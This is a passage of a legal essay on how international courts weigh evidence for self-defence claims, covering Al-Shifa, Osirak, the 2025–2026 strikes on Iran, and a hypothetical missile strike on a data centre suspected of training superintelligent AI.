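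Regojo Montero prefers to let a reasonable mistake reduce the reparations that the mistaken state owes, rather than remove the wrong altogether. If the mistake removed the wrong, the innocent state could not demand an end to the act as a wrongful one or take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps, short of force, to make a wrongdoer comply.

The 1996 settlement looks much like the middle position, since the United States paid and admitted nothing. But it paid voluntarily, more than seven years after the shootdown and only after Iran had sued. A legal duty to compensate would give the victims of the next mistake a claim that did not depend on the attacking state's goodwill. It would also remove much of the unfairness of excusing honest errors, though a rich state might come to treat compensation as an affordable cost of striking on weak evidence.

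### What a state would have to disclose

A court applying any rule that excuses only reasonable mistakes has to know what the state knew. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, criticise Milanovic's distinction between reasonable and unreasonable mistakes because it does not itself show how to tell them apart. Milanovic refers to the precautions an attacker could have taken, which is a start, but a judge can assess those only by examining how the decision was made.

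One of Milanovic's examples is an American bomber's destruction of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The United States said the crew had used an outdated map and thought the building was a Yugoslav supply office. Milanovic considers the mistake honest but probably not reasonable, because checking would have been easy. He can make that judgment only because the United States disclosed what had gone wrong. China and Serbia did not believe the explanation, and a court would have had to examine the map and the targeting files to settle the disagreement.

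Hathaway and Khan also object that lawyers tend to treat each mistake in isolation and overlook patterns. A crew that misreads its radar once may have been unlucky, but the mistake is harder to call reasonable if its navy has ignored earlier errors of the same kind. Evidence that it ignored them is in internal records that outsiders seldom see.

The burden of proof would presumably fall on the state that pleads the mistake, as it does on a state that claims an armed attack. That answers Sen and Ahmad's worry that the victims would have to disprove an honest belief. It also means a lenient rule could force a government to reveal more of its intelligence than a strict one. A state that really was attacked may find evidence afterwards that it is willing to show, and so keep its original sources secret. A state that was wrong will find no such evidence, so it has to show the reports it had on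 the day, how reliable their sources were, and what its own analysts had said against them.

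## Strikes on suspected weapons sites that no international court has judged

In August 1998 the United States destroyed a factory in Sudan because it believed the factory made an ingredient of nerve gas. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and in February 2026 they went to war with Iran. Each time, a government used force largely because of what it thought a site or programme was for, and kept much of its intelligence secret. No international court has ruled on any of these strikes. The argument over the evidence has taken place in letters to the Security Council, in American courts and among lawyers.

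### The factory in Khartoum

On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda, the network led by Osama bin Laden, bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Thirteen days later, American cruise missiles hit training camps in Afghanistan and the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan's capital. The strike on the factory killed one person.

The same day, the United States sent the Security Council an Article 51 report, the *Letter dated 20 August 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (UN Security Council, 1998). The United States claimed to have "convincing information from a variety of reliable sources" that bin Laden's organisation had carried out the bombings, which had killed 12 Americans and more than 250 other people. It also claimed to have convincing evidence that the organisation was preparing more attacks. The United States said it had repeatedly urged Sudan to stop cooperating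 with bin Laden.

The letter's wording about the factory was less careful. One sentence referred to an installation "at which chemical weapons have been produced", and another to a facility "being used to produce chemical weapons". Two days later President Bill Clinton made a narrower claim, telling Americans that the factory was producing "an ingredient essential for nerve gas". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, later quoted his words in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010).

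Unlike in *Oil Platforms*, there was little doubt about who had attacked the United States. But it did not accuse Sudan of bombing the embassies, so before the International Court of Justice it would have needed the judges to accept self-defence against an armed group on another state's territory, a question the Court left undecided in *Congo v. Uganda*. It would also have had to show that destroying this factory was necessary, which depended on what the factory made and for whom.

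### The soil sample

The public case against the factory rested mainly on a soil sample that American officials said contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. They also cited intercepted communications and contacts between the factory's staff and Iraqi weapons experts. According to Human Rights Watch's *Chemical and Biological Weapons*, the US government did not publish its evidence and refused to let an independent laboratory analyse the soil.

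*Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999), an article in the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*, reported that the government had released few details about the sample. It had supposedly been collected two months before the strike, and a laboratory had analysed it a month later.

The factory's owner, Salah Idris, commissioned his own study that September. European laboratories tested samples from the ruins for EMPTA, EMPA (its first breakdown product) and 25 pesticides from a related chemical family. They found no EMPTA or EMPA. One laboratory also added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and could recover less than 2 per cent of it after five days, but EMPA should last much longer, probably for years. British scientists had found a very similar substance in soil from a Kurdish village in Iraq four years after a chemical attack there.

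These results also cast some doubt on the American sample. Unless someone preserved it carefully, most of the EMPTA should have gone by the time the laboratory analysed the soil a month later. But a large spill could have left a trace, and Idris had paid for the study that found nothing. An independent test of the original sample would have been the obvious way to resolve the disagreement.

Even if the soil test was correct, the United States still had to show that the soil came from the factory, that the factory had made the chemical rather than stored it, that it was still doing so in August, and that bin Laden was involved. In a letter to Clinton, Human Rights Watch (1998) pointed out that the sample was equally consistent with production or storage that had ended. As with the missile in *Oil Platforms*, the American argument depended on several claims all being true.

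American officials also admitted they had not known the factory made medicines. They had thought it had no civilian purpose partly because its website, unlike those of other Sudanese drug companies, listed no products. Human Rights Watch called this evidence "hardly conclusive". It suggests nobody had made fairly simple enquiries, such as looking for the factory's medicines in Khartoum's pharmacies.

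Some American officials had doubts too. State Department analysts concluded that the evidence tying the factory to bin Laden or to chemical weapons was weak, and a senior intelligence official on the National Security Council staff had opposed the attack. Others continued to defend the strike. William Cohen, the secretary of defence in 1998, testified in 2004 that intelligence chiefs had told him "it never gets better than this" for such a target. He cited the factory's links to bin Laden and to Iraq's chemical weapons programme, the tight security during its construction, and reports from informants.

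Cohen may have seen better evidence than the public did. But without seeing that evidence, the International Court of Justice would probably have given his assurance as little weight as it gave Secretary of State Shultz's in *Nicaragua*.

### Sudan's request for an inquiry

Sudan asked the Security Council to send a fact-finding mission to the site. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, backed the request within days, according to the UN's record of a letter dated 25 August 1998 from Colombia's Permanent Representative. Sudan's ambassador, Erwa (1998), wrote in a *Letter dated 22 September 1998* that the chairman of the Organization of African Unity had told the General Assembly that month that Africa supported the request. In October diplomats in New York were still discussing a possible draft resolution, according to the record of the Irish parliament,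 the Oireachtas (1998). Sudan's Permanent Representative asked again in a letter dated 13 November 1998. The Council never sent a mission. The United States opposed one and could have vetoed it.

Human Rights Watch thought the American government's resistance suggested that it had "something to hide". The organisation was also critical of Sudan's government. It had reported opposition claims that Sudan stored chemical weapons for Iraq at a military complex south of Khartoum, and it wanted inspectors to visit other suspected sites as well. It also recalled that a Sudanese minister had offered in 1997 to admit inspectors, but only if they declared afterwards that they had found nothing.

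If EMPA lasts for years in soil, inspectors who arrived that autumn would have had a reasonable chance of finding it, which could have strengthened the American case without their seeing any secret intelligence. The United States might have feared that a negative result from a burnt-out site would look like proof of innocence. But by refusing, it gave up a chance at evidence it could have used in public and left Sudan's case unanswered. In December Sudan circulated an outside study of the allegations to UN members. In August 1999 it circulated a *Washington Post* article headlined "U.S. wasn't sure plant had nerve gas role", according to the UN's record of a letter from Sudan's Permanent Representative dated 23 August 1999.

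Sudan had no obvious way to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. The United States had ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction after *Nicaragua*, and Sudan had no treaty with the United States like the one Iran used in *Oil Platforms*.

### The owner's lawsuit

Idris and his company sued in the United States instead. They argued that the factory had no connection with chemical weapons or terrorism and had produced more than half the medicines used in Sudan. One set of courts rejected their claim for $50 million in compensation for the taking of their property. In a separate case, they sued for negligence, trespass, defamation and a breach of international law. By the time that case reached the full D.C. Circuit, they had dropped their demand for money and were asking the judges to declare that the government had broken international law by not compensating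 them and that officials had defamed them by linking them to bin Laden, and to order a retraction.

All nine judges agreed in June 2010 that the case could not go ahead. Five of them relied on the political question doctrine, under which American courts do not decide matters that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress. They held that they could not decide whether the attack was "mistaken and not justified" without reconsidering the president's decision to strike (pp. 15 to 17) and inventing a standard for when military action is justified. The other four thought the claims too weak in law for a federal court to hear.

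The case never reached trial, so the judges had to assume that everything Idris alleged was true, including his claim that the government had acted on "grossly incomplete research". He still lost, and no judge examined the soil sample. The majority stressed on page 18 that it was not implying the attack had been justified.

The United States had made a similar argument at the International Court of Justice, calling Nicaragua's case "an inherently political problem", and the court rejected it. The argument that judges lack standards to apply is also much weaker there, because Article 51 and the requirements of necessity and proportionality provide them. The American judges were concerned with the division of power inside their own government, and their ruling does not settle whether the strike was lawful under international law. But it means that people whose property an American strike destroys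 by mistake are unlikely to get a hearing in an American court.

### Whether a state must publish its evidence

In a 1999 article on the 1998 strikes in the *Yale Journal of International Law*, the American law professor Jules Lobel argued that a state using force against terrorists should meet a clear and stringent standard of evidence and disclose its evidence so that others can check it. Mary Ellen O'Connell, who infers the clear and convincing standard from American practice, has also argued for disclosure.

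Their best argument is that, without disclosure, a state claiming self-defence is the only judge of its own case. Article 51 allows self-defence only until the Security Council has acted, and the Council can hardly decide how to respond if it cannot tell whether the claim is true. Disclosure would matter most where no court has jurisdiction, as in Sudan's case.

Some governments reject any such duty for cyber attacks. States often rely on secret surveillance of the attacker's networks when they make these accusations. Brian Egan, then the State Department's Legal Adviser, said in 2016 that international law does not oblige a state to reveal the evidence behind its accusation before it responds. Jeremy Wright, the British attorney general, took the same position in 2018, and France and the Netherlands have since said much the same. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states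 should substantiate such accusations, but its report was not binding.

These governments are probably right that there is no general duty to publish evidence. Article 51 requires a state to report its measures but does not mention evidence. But the governments' statements were about attribution in cyberspace, where most responses involve no military force. A government may be entitled to keep its evidence secret after expelling diplomats or carrying out a minor cyber operation, but not necessarily after a missile strike that kills people.

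States also sometimes publish evidence when they want support. In October 2001 the British government released a paper on al-Qaeda's responsibility for the attacks of 11 September, but warned that it was not meant to prove a case in court. Such examples show that states can disclose evidence and that doing so is useful, but not that governments think the law requires it.

Human Rights Watch made a different legal argument when it asked Clinton for the evidence on Al-Shifa. Under the laws of war, commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and the group asked the government to show that they had. This duty applies even if the state had a right to use force. Because it concerns the care taken before a strike, it is close to the question of whether a mistake was reasonable.

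### Osirak and the three views of anticipatory self-defence

The United States could cite the embassy bombings in 1998, but Israel had no comparable attack to cite when it bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. Israel said Iraq planned to make nuclear weapons there for use against Israel. It also said it had to act before the reactor started up, because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

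On 19 June the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which "strongly condemns" the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and recognises Iraq's entitlement to redress. The Council noted that Iraq had joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. It also noted that the UN's nuclear inspectors, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), had reported that safeguards there had worked satisfactorily. Israel replied that inspections could not reliably uncover a secret programme.

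The resolution does not explain when, if ever, a state may strike first, and the governments that voted for it had different reasons. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) quotes an American statement that there was no evidence Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that "the military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not enough by itself. But Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, told the Council that her government considered the attack unlawful only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. On her reasoning, a similar strike might be lawful after negotiations had failed.

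Lawyers hold three main views on whether a state may use force before an attack:

- **Never lawful.** Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", so a state must wait until the attack has begun.
- **Lawful against an imminent attack.** A state may act when an attack is about to happen and nothing else will stop it. Supporters often cite the *Caroline* correspondence, with its requirement of an "instant, overwhelming" danger.
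- **Lawful at the last chance to act.** A state may strike when its enemy has committed itself to an attack and waiting would leave the state unable to defend itself, even if the attack is still some way off.

The reading that never allows a first strike follows the text most closely. It is also the easiest to apply in court, because judges can look for an attack that has already happened, such as a missile strike or an invasion. Many states favour this reading because they fear that stronger countries would abuse any exception. Its weakness is that a first attack with a modern weapon may destroy the victim's ability to respond.

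A panel of senior figures appointed by the UN secretary-general took the second view in 2004. It accepted force against an imminent attack, but thought that a state facing a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council, which could then test the intelligence before anyone acted on it. But a government may be unwilling to share its secrets with the Council's fifteen members, and any permanent member can veto action.

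The last-chance view has support in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* and among some British and American government lawyers. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published principles in 2012 that treat the likelihood of another opportunity to act as one factor in deciding whether an attack is imminent. He also wrote that a state need not know exactly where an attack will happen or what form it will take. This approach suits threats from terrorists or hidden weapons, but it makes a claim that an attack was imminent harder for a court to check. The judges would have to decide what another government intended and whether a later strike would have failed, and the best evidence of both is likely to be secret.

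Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor shows why the requirement of a commitment to attack matters. Israel could argue that the reactor was about to start up and that a later strike could have harmed many more civilians. That made it the last chance to destroy the reactor at lower risk to civilians, but Israel had published no proof that Iraq had decided to attack it with a weapon that did not yet exist. Without the requirement, a state could justify a strike on almost any facility that was about to become harder to bomb.

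The International Court of Justice has not chosen between these views. The question of an imminent attack did not arise in *Nicaragua* or *Congo v. Uganda*, and the judges left it open. In *Congo v. Uganda*, however, they rejected the use of force to protect "perceived security interests", which rules out a purely preventive strike against a threat that may never materialise.

### The attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025

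Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June, bombing three nuclear sites. Iran had built up more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far above the level ordinary power stations need but below the roughly 90 per cent usual for weapons.

On the first day, Israel's representative told the Security Council that the attack was self-defence. He accused Iran of obstructing inspectors and of developing "trigger mechanisms, detonation systems and warhead plans", according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. In a letter to the Council on 17 June, Israel said only that it was acting to defend its security. It did not mention Article 51 or expressly claim self-defence, as Just Security pointed out. If the dispute ever reached a court, Iran's lawyers could ask why Israel had left its legal basis out of the letter.

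The IAEA's public findings supported both sides. The agency had concluded that Iran's failure to cooperate fully raised questions for the Security Council. But its head, Rafael Grossi, said within days of the attack that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. The US Director of National Intelligence had testified in March that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader had not restarted the weapons programme he had suspended in 2003. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* cites both officials' statements as evidence against the later war.

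A finding of "no proof" does not mean there was no programme, especially since Iran had limited the inspectors' access. Israel may also have had intelligence it did not share with the agency. But a state claiming self-defence must prove its case, so it cannot win by showing that the inspectors might have missed something. The American testimony would be particularly awkward for the United States, because the Court gives weight to statements by senior officials that weaken their own government's case.

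Marko Milanovic thought the Israeli attack was almost certainly illegal. He was willing to consider the last-chance view, but saw little evidence that Iran had irrevocably committed to using a nuclear weapon against Israel once it had one. Iranian leaders' threats against Israel were relevant evidence of intent, but in *Oil Platforms* the Court held that a president's public threat did not prove his country had carried out a particular attack. A future attack would be even harder to prove from threats.

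The United States reported to the Council on 27 June, five days after its own strikes, and claimed collective self-defence of Israel. Under *Nicaragua*, that claim can succeed only if Israel had suffered an armed attack. A critic in Just Security objected that the letter did not identify which Iranian attack the United States was responding to.

### Whether the war had already begun

Some lawyers avoided the problem of imminence by arguing that Israel and Iran were already at war. Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie, two American law professors, described the Israeli attack of June 2025 as one more operation in an existing conflict, governed only by the law on how to fight. A reply published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law rejected this argument because it skipped the Charter's ban on force. The reply also criticised Iran's counterattacks as punitive reprisals rather than self-defence.

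The argument had some basis. Iran had openly fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, so nobody had to trace serial numbers or interpret satellite images to show who was responsible. One author quoted in Just Security's *Iran-Israel-U.S. Conflict Syllabus Supplement* thought that an ongoing conflict was a more viable basis for the June attack than anticipatory self-defence. But the October missile attack had ended eight months before the June attack, and Israel had already responded to it with force.

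The theory became more important after 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In its letter of 10 March, the United States claimed to be acting in an "ongoing international armed conflict" and in collective self-defence of Israel. It listed attacks by groups Iran had supported, including Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis. It argued that any assessment of imminence should consider Iran's conduct since the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. It also said that peaceful measures had failed.

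Brian Finucane, who had helped draft such letters for the United States, criticised these claims in Just Security. He argued that an existing conflict determines which rules apply to the fighting, but not whether a state may resume fighting. The June 2025 war had ended in a ceasefire, as the American defence secretary had said. The letter also did not explain how attacks by armed groups counted as attacks by Iran. Finucane noted that the United States had not used the events of 1979 to justify its strikes on Iran in 1987 and 1988, when those events were much more recent.

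The Court's judgments support most of these objections. Under *Nicaragua*, arming a group is not an armed attack, and in *Congo v. Uganda* the judges required proof that the state was behind the raids. The judges in *Nicaragua* also found that American force was unnecessary because it began months after the guerrillas' main offensive had failed. Eight months passed between the ceasefire of June 2025 and the attack of February 2026.

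Public statements also weakened the claim that Iran posed an imminent threat. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said shortly before the war that Iran was "not enriching right now", though he added that it was trying to regain the ability. The head of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned on 17 March and wrote that Iran had posed no imminent threat. Omani mediators had expected technical talks to continue the following week, which made it harder to argue that diplomacy had been exhausted.

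JINSA, a Washington think tank, defended the war in a commentary but conceded that the administration might struggle to answer criticism about imminence without releasing classified information. It found the ongoing conflict a more compelling justification, citing Iranian attacks on Israel and on American personnel, bases and ships. That justification is practical for a government with secret evidence, because past attacks are mostly public knowledge, whereas a claim about what Iran was about to do would have depended on intelligence. But the government then has to prove a different case, in which the threat from the nuclear programme may matter much less.

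The State Department published a fuller defence in April, which the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*. The department said its June 2025 letter had built on nine earlier letters to the Council since 2021, though it listed ten dates. It argued that Israel had asked for help and that the United States also had its own right of self-defence. A response in Just Security said the department had still not shown that Iran had carried out an armed attack on either country. Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026) reported that more than 100 experts in the United States had signed a statement calling the February attack a clear violation of the Charter.

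Most published legal analysis is against the strikes, but governments were less united. Spain and, at first, the United Kingdom restricted military cooperation with the United States. France, Germany and the United Kingdom urged Iran to negotiate without calling the attack unlawful, and Australia's prime minister supported the aim of keeping Iran from a nuclear weapon. In 1981, by contrast, every member of the Security Council condemned Israel. The change may reflect a more permissive view of the law, but it may equally reflect alliances and distrust of Iran.

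### Whether Iran can bring a case

No case over these strikes appears to be before the International Court of Justice. Israel National News' *Iran says it is suing US, Jordan, and Gulf states* (2026) reported in November that an Iranian vice-president had described cases in American and European courts and a complaint at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal about the June 2025 war. He said a second complaint, about the February 2026 attack, was nearly ready. Another official mentioned claims against Jordan and several Gulf states in Iranian and international courts, but the report does not name the International Court of Justice.

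Iran would have trouble finding a basis for jurisdiction at the Court. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it was ending the 1955 Treaty of Amity, which Iran had used in *Oil Platforms*. In the 1980s the United States and Israel both withdrew their general declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction. Iran made a declaration in 2023, but limited it to disputes about the immunity of states and their property. Iran would need the other side's agreement or a different treaty that covered at least part of the dispute.

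The Claims Tribunal offers Iran another route against the United States, though not against Israel. Iran and the United States created it in 1981 under the Algiers Accords, which ended the embassy hostage crisis. In those accords the United States pledged not to intervene politically or militarily in Iran's internal affairs, and Iran is presumably relying on that pledge. The arbitrators would first have to decide whether the pledge covers an air campaign and whether they have the power to hear the claim. If they decided yes on both, they might then have to consider self-defence and the evidence for it.

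## A strike on a suspected AI project under the Court's tests

No government appears to have bombed a data centre because of an AI model being trained there, but researchers have proposed or predicted such strikes. Based on the Court's past judgments, the attacking state would probably lose a case about one. It would have trouble proving what the computers were doing, and even perfect proof might not help, because training a model is hard to describe as an armed attack under present law.

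### Proposals to strike AI projects

In a 2023 article for *TIME*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which quotes the line, argues that such enforcement would probably be unnecessary once political leaders understood how dangerous an AI race is to everyone in it.

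Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later put the idea into treaty language. *Article XII*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would authorise "Protective Actions" against anyone developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects such AI to cause human extinction, published a nearly identical article with a commentary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. If there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is breaking the rules to build superintelligence, a party could respond with measures ranging from cyber sabotage to military attack. The draft cites Article 51 of the Charter,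 calls force a last resort and requires it to be necessary and proportionate.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang relied on deterrence instead of a treaty. They expected rivals to sabotage the AI projects of any state about to gain sole control of superintelligence, and called this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They treated missile strikes on data centres as a last resort that would probably be unnecessary, and denied advocating attacks.

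In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimated how China would respond if the United States led in AI development. He thought it 70 per cent likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or force, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The actions he considered ranged from cyber attacks to nuclear detonations, and he thought the violent ones much less likely, so on his view the chance of a missile strike is well below a quarter.

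Critics have mostly attacked the strategy. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND Corporation commentary, calls threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive, and warns that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the scheme needs laboratories secure enough to keep out thieves yet open enough for rival governments to see their progress, and that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime. Other RAND publications prefer to reduce the incentive to strike. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making countries better able to withstand a rival's advances.

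No binding treaty appears to restrict what models a state may train or to give foreign inspectors access to its data centres. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence, according to *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026). In December 2024 the UN General Assembly recalled that international law, including the Charter, applies to military AI, but its resolution set no new limits.

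### The data-centre strikes of March 2026

States have already bombed data centres in war, though for reasons other than stopping an AI project. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon sites in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), counts three sites and describes this as the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres in a military operation. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* leaves some doubt about the third site, in Bahrain, because the drone may have been aimed at something nearby. In the United Arab Emirates, people lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the sites there were still not working normally ten days later. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, by Moffet and Travers, reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at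 least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

Iranian state television said the purpose of striking the Amazon sites was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy operations. Iran did not claim that anyone was training a dangerous model there. The lawyers writing in Just Security objected that an attacker must establish what a building is used for before striking it, and must treat it as civilian if in doubt. They knew of no public evidence that any armed force was using the sites. They also thought that past use for training a military model would not make a data centre a lawful target if it no longer supported military operations.

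Those rules govern how to fight, and the article does not address whether Iran could claim self-defence. A government that bombed a data centre in peacetime would first have to answer whether it could claim self-defence.

### Whether the Court could hear the case

Suppose State A fires missiles at a data centre that a private company runs in State B, destroying the site and killing several technicians. State A's intelligence service had concluded from satellite and heat images, records of chip shipments, intercepted messages and one human source that the company was training a superintelligent model there. State A sends the Security Council an Article 51 report the same day, and State B sues.

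If both states have made general declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction, the judges can apply the Charter directly. Otherwise State B needs a treaty that covers part of the dispute, as Iran did.

State B might be able to base its claim on a commercial treaty, since companies sell computing power across borders. State A could reply that the site was military, but the International Court of Justice rejected that argument in *Oil Platforms*. It found no justification for treating the platforms as military installations that fell outside the treaty's protection of commerce. But Iran's claim still failed, because an American embargo had already stopped the relevant trade. By analogy, if State A had banned the sale of advanced chips to State B and refused to buy computing services from it, there might be no commerce between them for the strike to obstruct. State B could then lose the case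 even if the Court rejected State A's claim of self-defence.

### Whether training a model can be an armed attack

*Nicaragua* distinguishes armed attacks from lesser uses of force by their scale and effects. A training run has no violent effects outside the building. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen concluded that Chinese AI development was "extremely unlikely" to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States, so the United States could not respond in self-defence. Their reasoning does not depend on how capable the model is, although they were not writing about superintelligence.

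Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) take the opposite view in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a state seeking total dominance through superintelligence could be committing an act of war, because it might gain weapons that cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrent. On that view, sabotage is self-defence. They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect that to change as governments understand the danger.

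The Court would apply the law in force on the day of the strike, even though governments may well come to fear such a project as much as an invasion. So far, fear of what a rival could do with a new capability has not been enough to justify force in self-defence. In *Congo v. Uganda* the judges refused to extend Article 51 to "perceived security interests".

The argument also depends on which danger State A fears. If it fears that State B will use the model to attack, it is at least describing a future attack by a state. But the draft treaty's main concern is that nobody will be able to control the model. In that case, State B has not decided to attack anyone and would suffer from the disaster too. The danger looks more like a reactor about to melt down than an invasion, and Article 51 does not mention accidents. No court has ruled on such a case, but State A would find it very hard to identify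 an attacker.

State A could also claim anticipatory self-defence. Lawyers hold three main views on this. Roscini sets out a strict version, in which the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else. He finds no basis in Article 51 or state practice for a strike to prevent an attack that is merely possible. A training run with weeks left would fail his test, and so might a finished model that nobody had yet decided to use as a weapon.

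The more permissive last-chance view would suit State A better. A company can copy a finished model to many places, so the end of training may be the last moment when destroying one building would stop the project. This is probably State A's best legal argument, but supporters of the last-chance view also require the enemy to have committed itself to an attack. A company that trains a model to sell it has made no such commitment, and neither has its government.

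State A's position would be much better if the project had already seriously harmed it, for instance if an earlier model had carried out a destructive cyber attack on its power grid. State A would then be trying to prove a past event, and some of the evidence would be on its own territory.

### When a private company runs the site

State A knows where the data centre was, but it still has to connect the training run to State B. The Court did not attribute the contras' acts in general to the United States, or the acts of Bemba's rebels to Uganda, although both governments had given the groups substantial support. A tax break, a government contract or a minister's enthusiasm for AI would be weaker evidence than such support.

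Some governments have much closer ties to their companies. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold notes that leading Chinese AI firms must assist their government at any time. Such a duty shows that a government could have taken over a project, but to satisfy the "effective control" test, State A would need evidence that State B directed this training run.

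The company may not have known what was running on its machines, because data centres rent computing power to customers in other countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country with an employee in a second country who operates chips in a third. State A could bomb State B over a project that belonged to someone in State C, or to one of State A's own firms.

Judges Kooijmans and Simma would have allowed self-defence against armed groups that no state had sent. Under their approach, State A would not have to prove State B's involvement, but it would still have to show that the company had committed an armed attack. The draft treaty avoids the problem by allowing action against "a State or other actor".

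### Proving what the computers were doing

If the judges reached the evidence, they would find something comparable to each item in earlier cases:

| State A's evidence | Closest counterpart | What the judges made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | Images of alleged missile sites in *Oil Platforms* | Not clear enough, even with experts' help (para. 58) |
| Chip-shipment records | Serial numbers on nearby mines in *Oil Platforms* | "Highly suggestive, but not conclusive" (para. 71) |
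| Intercepted messages | Captured papers with a supposed code name in *Nicaragua* | Meaning uncertain without American experts (para. 141) |
| One human source | Kovacic, who saw mines being loaded, in *Corfu Channel* | Not enough without confirmation that the ships laid them (pp. 16–17) |

The images would be sharper today than in 1987, but they would not establish what work is done inside a building. They can show the building, its cooling equipment and roughly how much power it uses. Scher and colleagues, who want governments to monitor data centres, accept that power use, heat and network traffic seen from outside give only "some clues" about what happens inside. For reasonable assurance that nobody is doing forbidden work, they would want some combination of tamper-proof cameras, monitoring devices on the chips and inspectors in the building.

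A training run could easily escape notice. The H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in a little over two days. A superintelligent model would presumably need a much longer run, but a popular chatbot can also keep a data centre busy for months.

The shipment records would show what State B's company could do with its chips, but chip counts are a poor guide to progress. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Officials could also underestimate a developer that has few chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a strong model trained on far less hardware than its American rivals used.

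Intercepted messages could reveal the project's purpose, but engineers use code names and companies exaggerate. Several leading AI firms already say publicly that they want to build machines that surpass humans at everything, so a message in which a manager repeats this ambition would add little, just as President Khamenei's threat did not prove that Iran had fired the missile.

The human source may be the most useful of the four, especially if he is an engineer who saw the training code or the instructions that started the run. If he only heard about the run from a colleague, the judges would treat his account as hearsay. Naming an informant inside the company would put him in serious danger, but if State A kept him anonymous, State B's lawyers would argue that nobody can test what he says.

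State A might answer that its evidence is stronger taken together, as Judge Buergenthal argued about the missile. That is fair if the items are independent. But if the intercept records a manager boasting about the project, and the informant heard about it from the same manager, State A has only one report of the project's purpose under the single-source rule.

An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether reports are independent. State A's analysts first think it 10 per cent likely, or odds of 1 to 9, that the site is training a dangerous model. They then receive a report that is six times likelier if the suspicion is true than if it is false, which raises the odds to 6 to 9, or 40 per cent. A second, independent report of the same quality raises them to 36 to 9, or 80 per cent. If both reports come from the same manager, the second adds nothing and the figure should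 stay at 40 per cent, so analysts who missed the shared source would think the suspicion twice as likely as they should.

The result also depends on the starting figure. A government that began at 50 per cent would reach 86 per cent after a single report. Courts do not calculate this way, but the example shows why judges ask where each report came from, and why they might not share State A's confidence.

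The strike may have destroyed the best evidence, including the chips, the training records and the model. State A would probably have nothing from inside the building, just as the United States had nothing from the control centres at Salman and Nasr. Copies of the records and the model might survive on other servers, but State B or the company would control them and could choose what to release.

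Even the complete records might not settle the case. They could show how the company trained the model and how many operations the training used, but not what the finished model would have been able to do. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training produces particularly dangerous abilities. Each side would bring experts, as both sides did over the missile's range, and the judges could again decline to choose between them. Since State A has the burden of proof, its self-defence claim would then fail.

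### Necessity and earlier protest

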